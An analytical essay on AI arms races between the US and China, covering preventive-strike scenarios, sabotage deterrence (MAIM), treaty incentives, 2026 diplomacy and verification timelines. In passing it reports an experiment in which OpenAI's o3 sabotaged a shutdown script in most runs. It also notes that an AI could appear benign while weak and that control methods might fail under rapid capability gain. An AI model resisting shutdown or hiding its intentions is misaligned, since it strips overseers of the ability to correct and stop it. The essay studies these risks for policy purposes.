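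In scenario 4, the president orders the immediate bombing of China's AI laboratories because they are on track to finish a few months before the American ones. The Chinese programme is large enough for American spies to have found it. The American team works in submarines that China can't detect, so China can't bomb them in return. The generals worry that it will retaliate in some other way, so the president plans to tell the Chinese, as soon as the bombs fall, that the United States will treat them extremely well after the singularity if they do not strike back.

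This last promise is hard to reconcile with the attack. If China can trust an American promise of good treatment after an American intelligence explosion, the United States could presumably trust the same promise from China, and would have much less reason to attack. If such promises can't be trusted, China has little reason to refrain from attacking. The plan works only if America's promise is credible and China's is not, or if the president cares about winning for its own sake.

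In Scenario 5, which is much worse, American spies report that China is about to activate its seed AI. Using information from the CIA, the president's own AI team estimates a 20% chance that it will wipe out humanity. The president has telephoned the Chinese premier and urged him to slow down, but the premier denied having a programme and probably thought the call was a trick. His suspicion was reasonable, since the president admits that he would lie to gain time even if the Chinese AI were as safe as his own.

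The telephone call is an example of Fearon's problem of private information. In July 1914 Russian diplomats warned Germany that Russia would not stand by while Austria threatened Serbia. The warnings were sincere but had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. A true warning about an unsafe AI could fail for the same reason.

The spies cannot find the Chinese programme. The president decides that only killing almost everyone in China is likely to stop it, so he orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs. He does not threaten China first, because a threat would prompt it to move its team out of reach. He expects China to retaliate with biological weapons and hundreds of hydrogen bombs, and the fallout and disease to destroy humanity eventually unless someone intervenes. But he is 90% confident that his own team, safe in submarines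 and underground bases, can build an ultra-AI within 15 years, and that it could clean up the planet. With no rival left, the team could spend a decade making its AI safe. He concludes that war would "non-trivially increase the chance of mankind's survival" and is therefore his duty.

### Working the president's sum

Miller gave two of the probabilities but not the calculation, so this one is an illustration. If human extinction scores 0 and a safe AI scores 1, whether American or Chinese, waiting scores 0.8, because it carries a 20% chance of extinction. Striking scores 0.9 × s, where 0.9 is the chance that the United States builds its AI and s is the chance that the AI is safe and arrives in time to save the survivors. Striking is better only if s is greater than 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

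That requirement is hard to meet. If the AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a 90% chance of arriving in time, s is 0.81, which is too low, so the president should wait. But if he thinks a safe Chinese AI would be only half as good as an American one, waiting is worth 0.4, and striking is better if s is above 0.44. The table gives the threshold for s under other guesses.

| Chance that the rival's AI causes extinction | Rival's safe AI scores 1 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0.1 |
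|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Striking never wins | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The required s depends heavily on how much the president values a safe Chinese AI. At a 20% risk of extinction, lowering that value from 1 to 0.1 cuts the required s from 0.89 to 0.09. A president who hates or fears China enough will therefore find war justified on almost any estimate of the technical risk. That estimate is also unreliable, because it comes from spies who can't locate the programme and from a team that is competing with it.

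The sum also leaves out deaths in the war. Even with a perfect American AI team (s = 1), striking would lower the risk of extinction only from 20% to 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the American AI never arrives and the fallout kills the survivors. The world had about seven billion people when Miller wrote. If the president waits, the expected number of deaths is 20% of seven billion, or 1.4 billion. If he strikes, at least one billion people die for certain and there is a 10% chance that the other six billion die too, so the expected number is at least 1.6 billion. Even then, he should not strike if he counts only people already alive and values a Chinese AI as highly as an American one.

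Miller's president reaches the opposite conclusion partly because he also counts the "trillions and trillions" of people who could live after a friendly AI. A billion deaths are few by comparison, so he bases his decision on the ten percentage points. But a Chinese premier with the same beliefs about an American programme could make the same calculation, and each government would then have a reason to strike first.

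Fearon does not think that advanced AI gives governments a reason to attack a rival's programme. Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, he wrote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a decisive advantage is not likely enough to justify "intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks". He based this conclusion on his doubts about a disarming strike. If he is right, coming second in AI would be bad for a country but bearable, and the extreme version of Powell's calculation does not apply.

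In the same collection, Karl Mueller distinguishes the real strategic situation from what decision-makers think it is. A government might attack because it feared that a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if no AI could ever provide that ability. To prevent such attacks, Mueller suggests measures familiar from deterrence theory: making the facilities hard to hit, threatening retaliation, or reassuring the potential attacker by sharing information or technology. Retaliation could be difficult, he says, because a state may not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination.

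### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the motive for attack could be a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter it from trying.

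The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and eventually attack data centres with missiles. The three writers thought this standoff would arise naturally but would need upkeep. They recommended that rivals tell each other what they would do and when, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians, and develop ways to distinguish a dangerous project from computers that run consumer services.

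In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development carried out entirely by AI. The president in Miller's scenario 5 could not have singled out anything so specific, since he does not even know where the Chinese programme is. In another of Miller's scenarios, the whole Chinese effort consists of twenty software engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects now need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they can't easily be put underground. These data centres are also too large to fit in a submarine. Both a rival's programme and one's own are therefore easier to hit than Miller imagined.

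MAIM resembles the two ways to avoid preventive war in Fearon's model. A state that leaves its data centres open to attack limits the strength it gains, and a rival that can still disable them next month has less reason to start a war today. Sabotage would also do far less damage than the war in scenario 5, but governments may therefore resort to it more readily. If Powell's condition applied to sabotage, and the resulting conflict destroyed only 2% of what was at stake, a shift of just over two percentage points in the rival's chances would be enough to justify it.

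The history that Hendrycks and his colleagues cite includes Bertrand Russell's proposal for a preventive strike on the Soviet Union and American thinking about how to stop China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack in either case. These episodes support the claim that people seriously consider preventive attacks, but they also give a rival state reason to doubt that a government would carry one out.

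Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked, and they argued that MAIM would fall short on both. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone and can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

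Their reply answers the criticism but weakens the analogy. Two countries can deter each other with nuclear weapons for decades without either attacking. Under MAIM, if threats fail, a state has to attack a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable laboratories and hope that the rival doesn't respond with something worse.

### How would a state know when to act?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers and many AI developers with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than comparable American ones. Research spread across many laboratories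 is also harder to follow, and a sudden advance might leave no time to confirm what had happened.

Arnold worried that a state could either overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage a project that was only a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new design for AI models and find out only when China already had superintelligence. Because missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government would be more inclined to risk attacking a harmless project. Each side would also know that the other was frightened, which would give it a further reason to strike early. The spying meant to keep MAIM stable could make matters worse, since an agent who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

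An invented example shows how often a careful government might be wrong. Suppose that one in twenty large Chinese computing projects is a real bid for dominance, and that American intelligence raises the alarm for 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, the 50 real bids produce 45 alarms and the 950 harmless projects produce 95. About two-thirds of the 140 alarms are false, even though the analysts judge 90% of the projects correctly.

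Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think states would usually have time to react, because most projections say a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in that case, states could use the same monitoring to agree on an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety.

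They also deny that states need to spell out their limits precisely. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. The example is less reassuring for AI, because a country that loses its electricity supply knows that something has happened, and the attacker knows that it was an attack. A laboratory that hands more and more of its research to AI may cross the limit gradually, without its own government noticing when.

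Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would spy on each other and worry about surprise even without MAIM. But a government that has promised to respond to dangerous projects has to act on each alarm, including false ones. The best argument for the ladder is that starting with mild sabotage makes a mistake less harmful. This helps only if the rival sees a mild attack as a warning and not as the beginning of a larger one.

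### Would the threat slow the race or speed it up?

Rehman and colleagues, in an analysis for RAND that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubted that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A state that carries on with its project might avoid sabotage, and if it doesn't, it loses only the project it would otherwise have given up. Carrying on looks better unless the sabotage does some further harm.

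A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls it a delusion that deterrence will save anyone in this race. If the winner takes everything, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. Both may understand that the system could destroy them and still prefer that risk to certain defeat.

A threat of sabotage could strengthen this incentive, because a slow project is exposed for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful project takes 12 months and has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, while a hurried one takes four months and has a 20% chance. Without sabotage, the careful project is the better choice, succeeding 95% of the time against 80%. If rivals have a 10% chance of wrecking either project in any given month, the careful project has only a 28% chance of lasting 12 months, so it succeeds about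 27% of the time. The hurried project has a 66% chance of lasting four months and succeeds about 52% of the time, which makes it the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by proposing that rivals tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a developer has a reason to avoid them. If saboteurs had a 30% chance each month of wrecking a hurried project but still only 10% for a careful one, the hurried project would succeed 19% of the time, and the careful one would again be the better choice. But the saboteurs would have to be able to tell the two apart, which requires visibility that Arnold thinks they lack.

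They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a rival that refused to be deterred. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protect its project against sabotage, which would slow the project down. By ignoring warnings, refusing to negotiate and fortifying its data centres, it would also reveal its intentions. Other states could "then justifiably consider sober next steps". The wording is mild, but sabotage would already have failed by then and the remaining options would include war.

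A country with no serious AI programme of its own might turn to those options sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Exposed data centres would reassure Russia only if it believed that it could still disable them and that the United States would tolerate the attack.

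Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and stopping it is self-defence. Each government could sincerely believe this about the other's programme while regarding its own as defensive. Miles Brundage, also writing in the Kreps collection, accepts that a coalition might threaten force in extreme cases, but only against a state that has violated well-defined safety and security standards. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely when no such standards exist. Governments would have to agree on the standards before anyone could enforce them.

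## Would governments that saw the danger agree to hold back?

Shulman and Armstrong thought states had much stronger reasons to reach an agreement on AI than they ever had with nuclear weapons. If one more country builds a nuclear bomb, its neighbours are in more danger, but deterrence still works and the older nuclear powers still protect their allies. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a country that builds an AI capable of an intelligence explosion endangers everyone just by building it, because the AI may cause a catastrophe by accident, or it may work as intended and let its owner dominate everyone else.

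They also thought the worst outcome would be worse than that of a nuclear war. Survivors of a nuclear war that killed billions could probably rebuild civilisation eventually, whereas an AI that killed billions would probably leave no survivors. A state that monopolised an intelligence explosion might also entrench itself permanently, possibly as a totalitarian government.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose one more nuclear power would add a 0.1% chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people. A treaty that kept the country from building a bomb for 50 years would save about five million lives on average. With eight billion people alive, a treaty that removed a 1% risk of extinction from AI would save 80 million on average. Even if that treaty had only one chance in ten of working, it would save eight million on average, which is still more than the nuclear treaty.

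This comparison makes AI treaties look slightly better than it should, because preventing a war between existing nuclear powers would be worth far more than preventing one more country from joining them. The peace since 1945 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about an even chance of reaching 2011 without any.

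### A shared risk and a prize for the winner

Governments can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit all of them. Shulman and Armstrong described a collective action problem in which the winner of the race keeps most of the benefits but an accident threatens all of humanity. They thought developers who worked together and had plenty of time could very probably avoid an accident by giving up any approach that looked dangerous, but a race might not allow them that time.

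They gave some examples of how speed and safety might conflict. With more computing power, an AI could think much faster than people or run as a great many copies. Research would speed up, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. To act at that pace, the AI would need very general methods of making decisions, which are harder to predict and constrain. Safety tests might not reveal the problem, since an AI could seem benevolent while weak and do great harm once powerful.

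Shulman and Armstrong expected the governments with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk to take the lead. Only one government has to go ahead for the AI to be built. If five governments could each build it, and each had an independent 20% chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67%.

Two governments that understand the danger may still be unable to hold back. In an invented example, a government scores 100 if it wins the race safely, 20 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a careful project wins, the chance of disaster is 5%, and if a hurried one wins, it is 20%. A hurried project beats a careful one nine times out of ten, while two careful or two hurried projects are equally likely to win.

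| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Own project is careful** | 57 | 23.9 |
| **Own project is hurried** | 73.9 | 48 |

Each government scores higher by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and score 48 each, although they would have scored 57 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and Miller used the same idea in *Singularity Rising*. He thought rival nations might see that haste could destroy the world, "desperately wish to come to an agreement", and still fail to reach one.

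### The atmosphere-ignition calculations

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to consider whether merely testing a nuclear weapon could kill everyone by starting a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. They judged from informal calculations that this was extremely improbable, and the test went ahead. A more formal report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller confirmed the result in 1946, too late to inform the decision to test.

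Shulman and Armstrong concluded that this history is relatively weak evidence of whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe. The scientists' answer was reassuring, so nobody had to make that choice. If the scientists had put the risk at 5%, we would know much more about how governments behave.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes one of the physicists, Arthur Compton, from a 1959 magazine article, saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But Compton was not a head of government, and he never had to act on this principle.

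AI would also be a harder case than atmospheric ignition, because no accepted theory lets anyone calculate the risk. Physicists could check each other's calculations and agree, but a government that wants to go ahead with AI can probably find experts who will reassure it.

### Why governments might refuse

The civilian benefits of AI make it hard to restrict. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that each small advance brings large economic and humanitarian gains, which far outweigh its immediate drawbacks. More advanced AI could improve health, increase wealth and help with problems such as climate change. Voters would have to give up these benefits to avoid a danger that was distant, unfamiliar and unpredictable. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. They considered it more promising for the powers to agree to develop AI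 more slowly and safely and to share the benefits among them all.

A government that saw the danger might still press ahead for fear of a rival. Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, and described their answer in a footnote that Tomasik quotes. They considered whether the American military or another part of the government might try to prevent the creation of AI because an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The consensus was that they would not, since doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power created AI first. Chalmers added that, on this reasoning, American AI would be risky for the United States but Chinese AI would be far riskier.

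This was a conversation at a military academy, so it is weak evidence about what a president would do. But the reasoning has a gap that matters for governments too, because it assumes that China goes ahead whether or not the United States holds back. The footnote does not discuss an agreement, which would have to get China to hold back as well.

In a passage from *Accelerating AI* that Tomasik also quotes, McGinnis wrote that a global agreement to give up or regulate AI-driven weapons would face "the same insuperable obstacles nuclear disarmament has faced". He thought that such weapons bring nations power and prestige, and that international institutions could not verify a ban. The comparison is a little unfair, since disarmament requires states to scrap weapons they already own. In 2010 no state had an AI capable of an intelligence explosion, so a treaty would only have required them not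 to build one. McGinnis was also writing about weapons, and a general willing to own a dangerous weapon may feel differently about a machine that could kill its owner.

Ted Greenwood's work, which Tomasik found discouraging, makes a stronger historical case against arms control. In 1986 Greenwood looked at nuclear agreements and found none that had stopped a technological change the United States wanted and was able to make while the agreement lasted. On the Soviet side he found one possible case, the SALT II treaty, which may have held back some programmes by limiting how many separately aimed warheads existing missiles could carry. In 1990 he added that the INF Treaty was arguably more significant, but had stopped only one use of a technology that both sides already understood.

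By Greenwood's account, an effective AI agreement would do something that American arms control had not done before. But his cases were all nuclear, and none involved a technology whose development might kill its developers. Shulman and Armstrong's argument depends on this difference. If leaders believed such an accident could happen, they might stop wanting the technology, and then Greenwood's rule would not apply.

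Tomasik cited bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as more hopeful precedents. A commenter on his post replied that chemical weapons don't work very well. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway took far more expertise than a small or medium-sized bombing but caused about as many casualties. The commenter thought armies had stopped using chemical weapons for practical reasons as much as moral ones, an explanation that fits Greenwood's rule better than Tomasik's hopes.

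### Would a warning start the race?

Governments must know about the danger before they can agree to hold back, but telling them might start the race early and leave less time for safety research, as Tomasik's friend warned. The West Point conversation suggests how that might happen, since the officers and cadets went straight from the danger of AI to the danger of a foreign power having it first.

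Tomasik had several reasons for speaking up anyway. He thought nobody could suppress the basic idea, which governments already knew and popular films had already explored. He also thought governments would need to understand the problem before they could develop ways to verify an agreement. And talking about an arms race gave people a concrete reason to want better global governance, which he found more persuasive than a general wish for harmony.

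His most important reason was timing. If governments considered the problem decades before strong AI was feasible, they would see that they had time to negotiate without losing much ground, and would be less likely to panic. Most AI research seemed to be public in 2013, so a country that delayed its own programme would not fall far behind.

He was less sure than this list suggests. He noted that few analysts of military arms races worry about discussing them, but also that analysts who do worry would keep quiet. He mentioned the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each publish something on their own, and the most optimistic of them will do so even if most of the others think it harmful. If the subject did prove too dangerous to discuss, he suggested that people could promote international cooperation without explaining their reasons.

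Commenters on Tomasik's post agreed on little. One hoped that governments, which were still getting used to the internet, would overlook AI until it was too late for them to control it, and thought people should encourage this. Another objected that nobody can warn of AI's dangers without advertising its power, and that responsible developers who heed the warning may leave the field to irresponsible ones. A third asked whether Tomasik had really published an idea while still unsure whether anyone should publish it. He replied that he had first consulted people in two private conversations, and that the consensus favoured posting.

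Tomasik also told the commenters that a race between two governments might be better than a "Wild West" of private developers. Two governments can make a treaty and punish each other for breaking it, which is much harder for a dozen companies. One commenter replied that governments have frightening goals of their own. Another raised a verification problem, doubting that surveillance could ever be good enough to catch a few programmers working in secret.

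Several commenters thought AI research was a prisoners' dilemma and expected no cooperation. Tomasik answered that governments would play it repeatedly, so each could respond if another moved faster than agreed, and that an international body could also pay countries to comply. The threat of a response works only while more rounds remain, and a country that had completed an intelligence explosion might no longer care how the others responded. Another commenter, annoyed by Miller's scenarios of nuclear war, said that an unsafe AI would kill everybody no matter who built it, so every country had a reason not to build one.

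### Are the reasons for racing reasons to cooperate?

Katzke and Futerman developed a similar idea into a full argument, addressed to Americans who wanted a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China. These Americans assumed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and tries to show that they make racing a mistake.

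The first danger is that China or Russia would attack the American project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman saw only three reasons such an attack might not happen. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, which they thought unlikely at the scale required. Or China might expect to win the race, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

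They also argued that a decisive advantage makes losing control of the AI both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it. As the earlier calculations about short leads showed, an AI would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very fast, and control methods developed for weaker systems might fail during such a rise.

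Even if the United States won and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. They could then stage a coup much more easily. Katzke and Futerman thought this might well destroy the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend.

They concluded that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. They gave each state a score of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but that must be a slip, since holding back would then always be better and there would be no dilemma. With the 2 going to the state that races, a state should hold back if it thinks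 the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. This is why they thought verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

The invented example from earlier shows how much this depends on the risk. The table below changes only the chance that a hurried project ends in disaster, which can include war or a coup as well as an accident. As before, a careful project has a 5% chance of disaster, and a government scores 57 when both sides are careful.

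| Chance of disaster if a hurried project wins | Score for hurrying while the rival is careful | Confidence in the rival needed before being careful is better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.9 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40% | 55.9 | 93% |
| 50% | 46.9 | 53% |
| 60% | 37.9 | 28% |

If the risk is 20%, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, and at 40% it is a trust dilemma, though one that requires a great deal of trust. Katzke and Futerman are in effect arguing that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should also believe in a high risk. That seems right about war and at least plausible about losing control. But the leaders who decide whether to race will use their own estimates. A president who trusts the country's engineers and expects China to back down will put the risk at 20% or less and will race.

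*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how such a president might reason. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. The agreement could be imperfect, as long as the president believed it would reduce the risk that far.

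Katzke and Futerman also answered the objection about civilian benefits. They conceded that a treaty on all AI would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are almost impossible to separate. But they argued that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to distinguish, and that no economy would depend on it yet. This would be less true if ordinary commercial models improved gradually until one could set off an intelligence explosion.

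### The case against any AI treaty

In July 2026, an American semiconductor entrepreneur and a national security scholar made the opposite argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). They argued that China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cited as precedents Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, the poor Soviet record of keeping arms agreements, and the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of that technology, and some of the people trained to use it, ended up in weapons programmes.

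Dodge and Hochberg also called AI arms control a category error. Inspectors can count missiles under a nuclear treaty, but they could not see any change in an AI model that switched from writing a legal brief to helping design a protein. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the section containing this argument. They argued that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips, software and manufacturing equipment it needs. They estimated that this advantage would last five to ten years, and admitted that current controls have gaps. A review of Chinese tender documents, for example, found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

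Their argument about incentives is sound. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader down, and it may not be sincere about a treaty. But it also has the most to fear from a rival's decisive advantage, so it may genuinely want one. The historical record is also more mixed than they suggest, since START seems to have worked.

The bigger weakness in Dodge and Hochberg's argument is that they treat AI almost entirely as a source of national power. Shulman and Armstrong's case for an agreement also rested on the risk of an accident, and a government that cheats on a safety agreement does not escape an accident that it causes. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. They say that AI is developing "a mind of their own"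 and that finding some way to control its spread is "incredibly important", but they don't explain why going as fast as possible would make such systems safer.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials favoured the talks because Washington would learn what China could do and where it was vulnerable. Learning about a rival is a more modest aim than restraint, but a government has no basis for trusting a rival it knows little about.

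After a first round, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The West Point group had predicted much the same reasoning.

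Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November, and it is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

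The agreement extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

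The leaders were more formal about nuclear weapons than about military AI. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The American claim about military AI came from a cabinet member in a television interview. The governments did not act as though they thought an AI agreement was more important than a nuclear one.

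The military understanding fits Greenwood's rule. Generals have their own reasons for wanting to stay in charge of major operations, so neither side gave up much that it wanted. The understanding also has little to do with the danger that Shulman and Armstrong described, because an intelligence explosion would begin in research, long before anyone asked an AI to approve an attack.

Even where the two governments wanted the same thing, they kept competing for it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Bessent leads the American side in relations with China, but his department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The restriction resembled the policy of denial that Dodge and Hochberg recommended, although they would not have combined it with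 talks. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump's position on AI regulation is unclear. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Mint, citing Fox News, reports that he told an interviewer that he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant that each country should write its own.

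These events are a poor test of *The Manhattan Trap*, which predicts restraint only if leaders believe that racing is extremely dangerous for their own countries. Their adoption of the phrase "super intelligence" does not show that they believe this. The events count more clearly against Tomasik's hope that an early warning would lead to early negotiation. He had imagined governments talking decades before strong AI was feasible. By the time of the September announcement, AI models could already find thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, as Dodge and Hochberg describe, and each government was trying to get ahead.

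Tomasik also expected governments to take over AI development, and so far they have not. In the United States, the nearest thing to an agreement on how to build AI safely is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some dates that officials and the companies set on 3 December for carrying it out. Each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

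These measures could make an accident less likely, and a company can adopt them without waiting for China. But none of the milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that thought an auditor was slowing it down would have the same reason to cut corners as a government in a race. Chinese developers are also not part of the accord.

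## What would treaty inspectors have to find, and how soon?

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Getting this material is the hardest step, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), and inspectors can track it because it is rare and radioactive. AI has no such bottleneck. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong listed only skilled researchers and computing hardware as inputs, and an advanced country has plenty of both in its universities, banks and games companies. An agreement would therefore need "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout every country that joined.

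One of the presidents in *Singularity Rising* gives up on inspections for much the same reason. In scenario 2, which also appears under Tomasik's essay, he doubts that the CIA can penetrate China's twenty-engineer programme. The American programme is also small enough to hide. He considered proposing that each country monitor the other's work, but realised that both would show inspectors a fake programme and continue the real one in secret. So he orders his generals to proceed quickly.

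The fake programme costs little only because the real one does. A government can easily find another twenty engineers, but a second uranium enrichment plant would need its own uranium, centrifuges and power supply. Whether the president was right to give up depends on whether an advanced AI programme is more like the team of engineers or the enrichment plant.

### Detection, response and breakout

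Inspectors also have to be quick. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, whereas a secret intelligence explosion might leave the violator strong enough to withstand later sanctions. Let D be the time from the start of cheating until other governments detect it, R the further time they need to stop it, and B the violator's breakout time. The agreement holds only if

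D + R < B.

A violator might be 18 months of research, at the ordinary pace, from a position that others can no longer reverse. If inspectors take six months to find the project, and governments take another four to agree on a response and shut it down, D + R is ten months. If the violator's AI makes research 1.5 times faster, B is 12 months and the agreement holds with two months to spare.

If AI makes research five times faster, B is 3.6 months, and the violator finishes before the inspectors have noticed anything. By month 10 it has had another 6.4 months, enough for progress that would ordinarily take 32 months. To stop the violator from finishing, inspectors and governments together would have to act within 3.6 months, perhaps with the help of AI. If AI made research 20 times faster, they would have 27 days.

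Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors have provided "information, not a warning" if they discover the training of a banned model only after someone has finished it and copied the model.

Early detection is also no use if nobody can stop the violator. The first international inspections in North Korea found that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. D was short enough in that case, but R never ended, because years of diplomacy failed to stop North Korea from building the bomb.

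### Decades of practice with nuclear weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, took about forty years to reach its present strength. It was already checking some nuclear exports a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. From the early 1970s it inspected all the nuclear sites that the treaty's non-nuclear members declared, but its agreements with them were not meant to uncover secret ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities without the inspectors noticing. Iraq came close to making a bomb in the early 1990s, which persuaded governments to negotiate Additional Protocols. These came into use in the late 1990s and let inspectors ask to visit almost any location in a country.

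The superpowers were slow to accept inspectors too. They verified their first agreements, in 1972, mainly with satellites, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. They accepted on-site inspections for medium-range missiles in the INF Treaty, and only later for long-range ones. The network of 300 stations that detects nuclear tests has taken more than two decades to build.

Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind. This is encouraging, although few states have tried to cheat under those systems. The inspectors also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to learn of most suspected secret sites.

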